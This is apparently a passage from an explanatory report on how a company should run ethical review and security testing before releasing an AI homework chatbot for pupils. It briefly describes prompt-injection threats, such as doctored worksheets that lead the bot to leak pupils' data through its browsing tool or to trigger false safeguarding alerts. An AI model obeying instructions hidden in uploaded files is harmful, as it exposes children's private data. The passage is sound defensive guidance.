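*ISO/IEC 42005*, an international standard from May 2025, gives more detailed guidance on impact assessments. It covers when to carry out and repeat an assessment, who should be responsible for it, who should approve the result, and which uses need extra scrutiny. The written assessment should describe the system, its data, and the setting in which people will use it. It should identify who may benefit or suffer, consider foreseeable misuse, and explain what the company will do about the harms.

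ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance rather than requirements, so a company can't be certified for following it. A company can be certified to a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a system for managing AI, including a process for impact assessments. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot among the products the company's certification covers.

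An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 checks how a company manages AI, not whether each reply is safe. The homework company could therefore be certified even if its impact assessment covered eating disorders in one careless line. Neither NIST nor the ISO standards set a failure rate at which a company must stop a launch, so the company has to choose its own limits. It should set them before it sees the test results, because people facing a deadline are tempted to accept poor results.

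### The homework bot goes through both reviews

Suppose the homework company has 50,000 pupils ready to start in September. It asks one person to lead the ethical review and another to lead the security tests. Both begin with the bot's intended use, and they agree on a single page that states who the bot is for, what it stores about them and which tools it can use.

The ethics lead adds what pupils will probably do anyway, such as asking about a painkiller or confiding in the bot at night. She also lists unsupported uses (Microsoft's term for foreseeable uses that a product wasn't designed or tested for), including counselling. Pupils may still ask the bot for that kind of help, so the company has to decide how it will respond. The security lead adds what an attacker would want, including the pupils' records and control of the browsing tool.

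Next, they list the people the bot could affect, including some who never use it, such as a local councillor whom the bot might falsely accuse of fraud. The security lead lists possible attackers, from the author of a doctored worksheet to a pupil looking for bomb-making instructions. A violent adult at home appears on both lists, though a threat model limited to outsiders would omit him. He may know the child's password, and could then read what she told the bot about him without any technical skill.

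The ethics lead writes the impact assessment with a school counsellor. If one pupil in 10,000 has stopped eating, the company can expect about five among its 50,000 pupils. The assessment records what could happen to them, how serious it would be, what the bot should do and who must receive an alert. It also records that two of the first schools have nobody available after four o'clock. Changing the model cannot fix this, so the company must arrange for somebody else to respond or tell pupils clearly that nobody will see an alert until morning.

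Meanwhile, the security lead draws up the threat model by tracing the worksheet attack from the upload to the leak. The company could stop the attack at several points. It can limit the browsing tool to approved sites and stop the bot from putting personal data into web addresses. It can also withhold pupils' surnames from the model, which can explain Newton's laws without them.

Both leads test the same frozen version of the product, so a change made for one doesn't invalidate the other's results. The security lead tries 300 doctored worksheets and keeps changing the ones that don't work as attacks. A single successful attack requires a fix. The counsellor and her colleagues pose as pupils in difficulty in 60 long conversations and grade the replies. Even if they find no severe failures, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 5 per cent, so they try more versions of the hardest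 cases.

When test results prompt new safeguards, the ethics and security leads each check them for side effects. The ethics lead wants the bot to alert the school's safeguarding lead when a pupil seems to be in danger. The security lead points out that a prankster could set off false alerts about a classmate, either directly or by hiding an instruction in a worksheet. They decide that each alert should include the messages that triggered it, so a person can judge them, and that text from uploaded files should not be able to trigger an alert.

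Each lead writes a recommendation on release, and either can stop the launch. The chief executive can overrule them only in writing, with reasons that the board and the schools will see. The leads recommend a limited launch in schools that have agreed to answer alerts.

A limited start is useful for finding common faults. Microsoft similarly offered Copilot Health first to selected American adults, the group it had studied before release. But if one pupil in 10,000 has stopped eating, the homework company's trial with 500 pupils has only about a 5 per cent chance of including even one such pupil. The company can't conclude from a month without reported problems that the bot handles these conversations well.

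Once the bot is in use, the security lead watches for unusual browsing and the ethics lead has people read a sample of conversations, including some that no filter flagged. The company tests the bot again whenever it introduces a new model, system prompt or tool. It also reviews the bot's intended use every year in case pupils have started to use it differently.

The two leads share one emergency number, but the first steps depend on the type of incident. After a worksheet attack, staff disable the browsing tool, preserve the evidence and tell the schools whose data leaked. After a reply like the one the girl received, they make sure somebody reaches the pupil before they look for the cause and search for other pupils who may have received similar advice.

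| | Ethical review | Security testing |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Whom could the bot hurt even if nobody attacks it? | Who could attack the bot or use it against pupils, and how? |
| Who answers | Ethics lead, counsellor, child safety specialist, schools, pupils and parents | Security lead, engineers, outside testers, data protection specialist |
| Evidence | Impact assessment, graded conversations, proof that someone will answer alerts | Threat model, attempted attacks, records of who can reach pupils' data |
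| What stops the launch | A severe failure in a test conversation, or alerts that nobody will answer | A working attack that exposes pupils' data, or a tool nobody has tested |

### Where the reviews conflict

Logs of pupils' chats help staff find harmful replies and reconstruct attacks. Microsoft learned the value of logs when outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. With only that log, Microsoft might not have been able to tell whether anyone had exploited the fault, but it had a second, more detailed set of records. Its staff analysed more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of exploitation, and repaired the fault.

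But the homework company's logs would include what the girl wrote about her body and what another child wrote about being hit. If thieves stole the logs, they would have details far more private than pupils' names. The girl's stepfather or a curious teacher might also misuse the logs without breaking in.

The company could keep only flagged replies. The filter described earlier flags 5,095 of a million replies, so this would cut the number stored by more than 99 per cent. But it would leave no record of the five harmful replies that the filter missed, which the company most needs to study. A reasonable compromise is to keep all chats for a few weeks under tight access controls, and then keep only the flagged ones and a small random sample with names removed. The company should explain this to schools and pupils in advance.

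Explaining why a question was blocked creates a similar problem. If the bot blocks a history question about propaganda, the pupil deserves to know why and how to rephrase it, but an attacker can use the same explanation to work out what the filter looks for. The company can give a general reason and suggest a safe way to continue without revealing the exact rule or score.

The reviewers may also disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. When Microsoft tested speech input for Phi-4, one of its small models, the model inferred sensitive characteristics such as personality or region of origin from people's voices in 27 per cent of test prompts. A system message telling it not to do this cut the rate to 0.4 per cent. An ethics reviewer could fairly call that a large improvement for ordinary users. A security reviewer would want to know whether an attacker could get the model to ignore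 the message, which the 0.4 per cent figure doesn't measure.

When staff discover a data leak, they may need to change a filter within an hour, which leaves no time to repeat 60 long conversations. If the new filter blocks every message that mentions a stranger, it might also block a pupil who is trying to report one. The company should allow the emergency fix, but set a deadline for checking how it affects ordinary users and let staff reverse it if necessary.

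Security staff usually keep the details of a flaw private until they have fixed it. But parents may need to know immediately about a dangerous reply, even if the company doesn't yet understand the cause. The company can warn them about the kind of advice the bot gave without publishing the prompt that produced it.

### Whether reviewers have power

A written right to stop a launch has little effect if people are afraid to use it. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launch dates. Their concerns were hard to express in the metrics managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising problems also put them at personal risk, especially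 those from marginalised groups.

Newer research finds more formal structures but many of the same obstacles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, ethical work often depended on a few enthusiasts. Some organisations told staff to respond to public disasters, and ideally avoid them, but not to look actively for harmful bias. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe specialist jobs, regular tests and standard documents. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

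Those targets can motivate people to do dull but useful work. They can also lead people to focus more on completing forms than on making the product safer, and some practitioners worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise. Practitioners still report too little training and uneven support from their organisations. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic help or assigned people with the right expertise.

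The review is better evidence about people's experiences than about results. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show whether people feel ignored or supported, but not how many harmful releases a stronger ethical review would prevent. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field but are also connected to a company whose practices the review covers.

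Product managers often have more influence over a release than ethics specialists do. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) draws on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management. When responsibility was spread among many people, managers were less able to act on ethical concerns. Leadership commitment and clear principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely.

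The size of that increase depends on the starting point. A practice could become 14 times more likely by rising from 1 to 14 per cent of managers, or from 5 to 70 per cent. "Up to" also means that the effect on other practices was smaller. Companies whose leaders care about ethics may also differ in other ways that could affect the result, such as having more money for tests. The finding still supports writing one person's name beside each risk. If the homework company makes everyone responsible for the girl, each person may assume that somebody else has tested that conversation.

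Stanford University has tried giving reviewers a stronger position by withholding grants until researchers complete an ethical review. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Researchers had to explain the risks their proposed AI project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read these statements and could ask for changes. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who responded to a survey afterwards, 58 per cent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

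The design has two advantages that a company could copy. Reviewers control something the researchers want, and they get involved before anyone has spent months building the wrong thing. If the homework company decided at the first design meeting to send the bot's alerts to a staffed service, it might only need to adjust its budget, whereas making that change the week before term could delay the launch.

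Stanford's results are encouraging, but they rely on the researchers' own accounts, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph to a different project. A company also faces pressures that a grant panel doesn't, such as the risk that a rival will launch first. Meta's chief ethicist approved standards that allowed romantic conversations with children, so a company needs reviewers with good judgement as well as authority.

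### One team or two

A single team could handle both kinds of harm, as Microsoft's AI Red Team already tests for both. An attack can expose a weakness that also affects ordinary users, such as poor safety training in a pupil's first language. Someone who understands the whole product may also notice when a safeguard against one problem creates another. A single team needs only one description of the product and one set of tests, which matters to a company with 20 employees.

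The main danger is that security work will crowd out ethical review. When a database leaks, it is usually clear who should fix it and how, but people may argue for weeks about how a product should reply to a hungry teenager. In its report on 2024, Microsoft said that all of its major AI incidents involved people with malicious intent, and that none resulted from a malfunction or from harmless use. Its products may have been safe for ordinary users, or the company may have been better at detecting attacks than other harms. Security researchers know where to report a flaw, but a girl who has received bad advice may not realise that anything went wrong.

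The figures for 2025 include more of these harms. Microsoft's Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The company classified 13.0 per cent of cases as harm that came from the AI itself and 21.3 per cent as information disclosure. If these shares refer to the 600 cases, about 80 concerned harmful output. This count includes only cases that people recognised and reported, so it is a poor measure of how often such harm occurs.

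Separate teams for ethical review and security testing can each protect their own budget and expertise, and they may also catch more mistakes. If each team has an independent 80 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous fault, at least one will spot it 96 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks if both rely on the same tests, and disappears for faults that only one team is trained to see. Giving both teams a veto also causes more delays. If each wrongly stops 10 per cent of harmless releases, again independently, together they will stop 19 per cent.

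Larger companies may have a third group, trust and safety staff, who write platform rules, investigate abuse and moderate content. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from responsible AI staff, who work on a system during its development. Trust and safety staff traditionally responded after harm had occurred, but they are becoming more involved in design, and many jobs in the two groups are now similar. Their experience of real users would be valuable in a release review, and a company that leaves them out may approve a bot without consulting the people who will have to deal with complaints about it.

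The stronger case is for ethical review and security testing to share work but keep separate authority. The homework company needs only one product description, one frozen version of the bot and one emergency number for both. But the person who judges the bot's replies to pupils should not report to the person who judges its defences, and neither should be able to approve the other's part. In a very small company, the person judging the replies might be a counsellor who works there two days a month.

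### Approval from inside or outside

Internal reviewers know the product, can read its code and chats, and can join the work from the start. They can also act quickly. An outside body would struggle to examine ten Microsoft releases every working day, and waiting for its review might delay a change that makes a product safer. Employees who have worked with a team for years may also hear about a problem that nobody would put in writing for a stranger.

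Internal testers have a weakness, which is that the company whose products they test also pays and promotes them. Microsoft reduces this problem by keeping its AI Red Team independent of the teams that build products. But according to Microsoft, the team usually tests only products the company considers high-risk. The developers of other products generally test their own work, and reviewers look at the results before launch. A high-risk product that is mistakenly classified as lower-risk early on can therefore miss its most independent test.

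Outside reviewers have less to lose by saying no than employees do, and they may know things that nobody in the company does. Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with another eight firms and government institutes that had expertise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These partners can find faults and recommend changes, but Microsoft doesn't describe any of them as able to stop a release. An outside expert whose report goes only to the product team has little power, because the team can ignore it.

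Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest, because a firm that wants another contract may soften its findings. A reviewer who spends two days with the homework bot may miss the slow conversation in which the girl reveals that she is hungry. The company could reduce both problems by paying for the review in advance, letting the schools choose the reviewer, and agreeing that the schools will receive the full findings when it does, except for details that would help an attacker.

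Internal approval is enough for most changes to the homework bot, as long as the company keeps a record that outsiders can later check. But before the first launch to children, or any update that changes how the bot responds to distress, someone outside the company should be able to say that the bot isn't ready. The schools should hear any such objection before they sign the contract.
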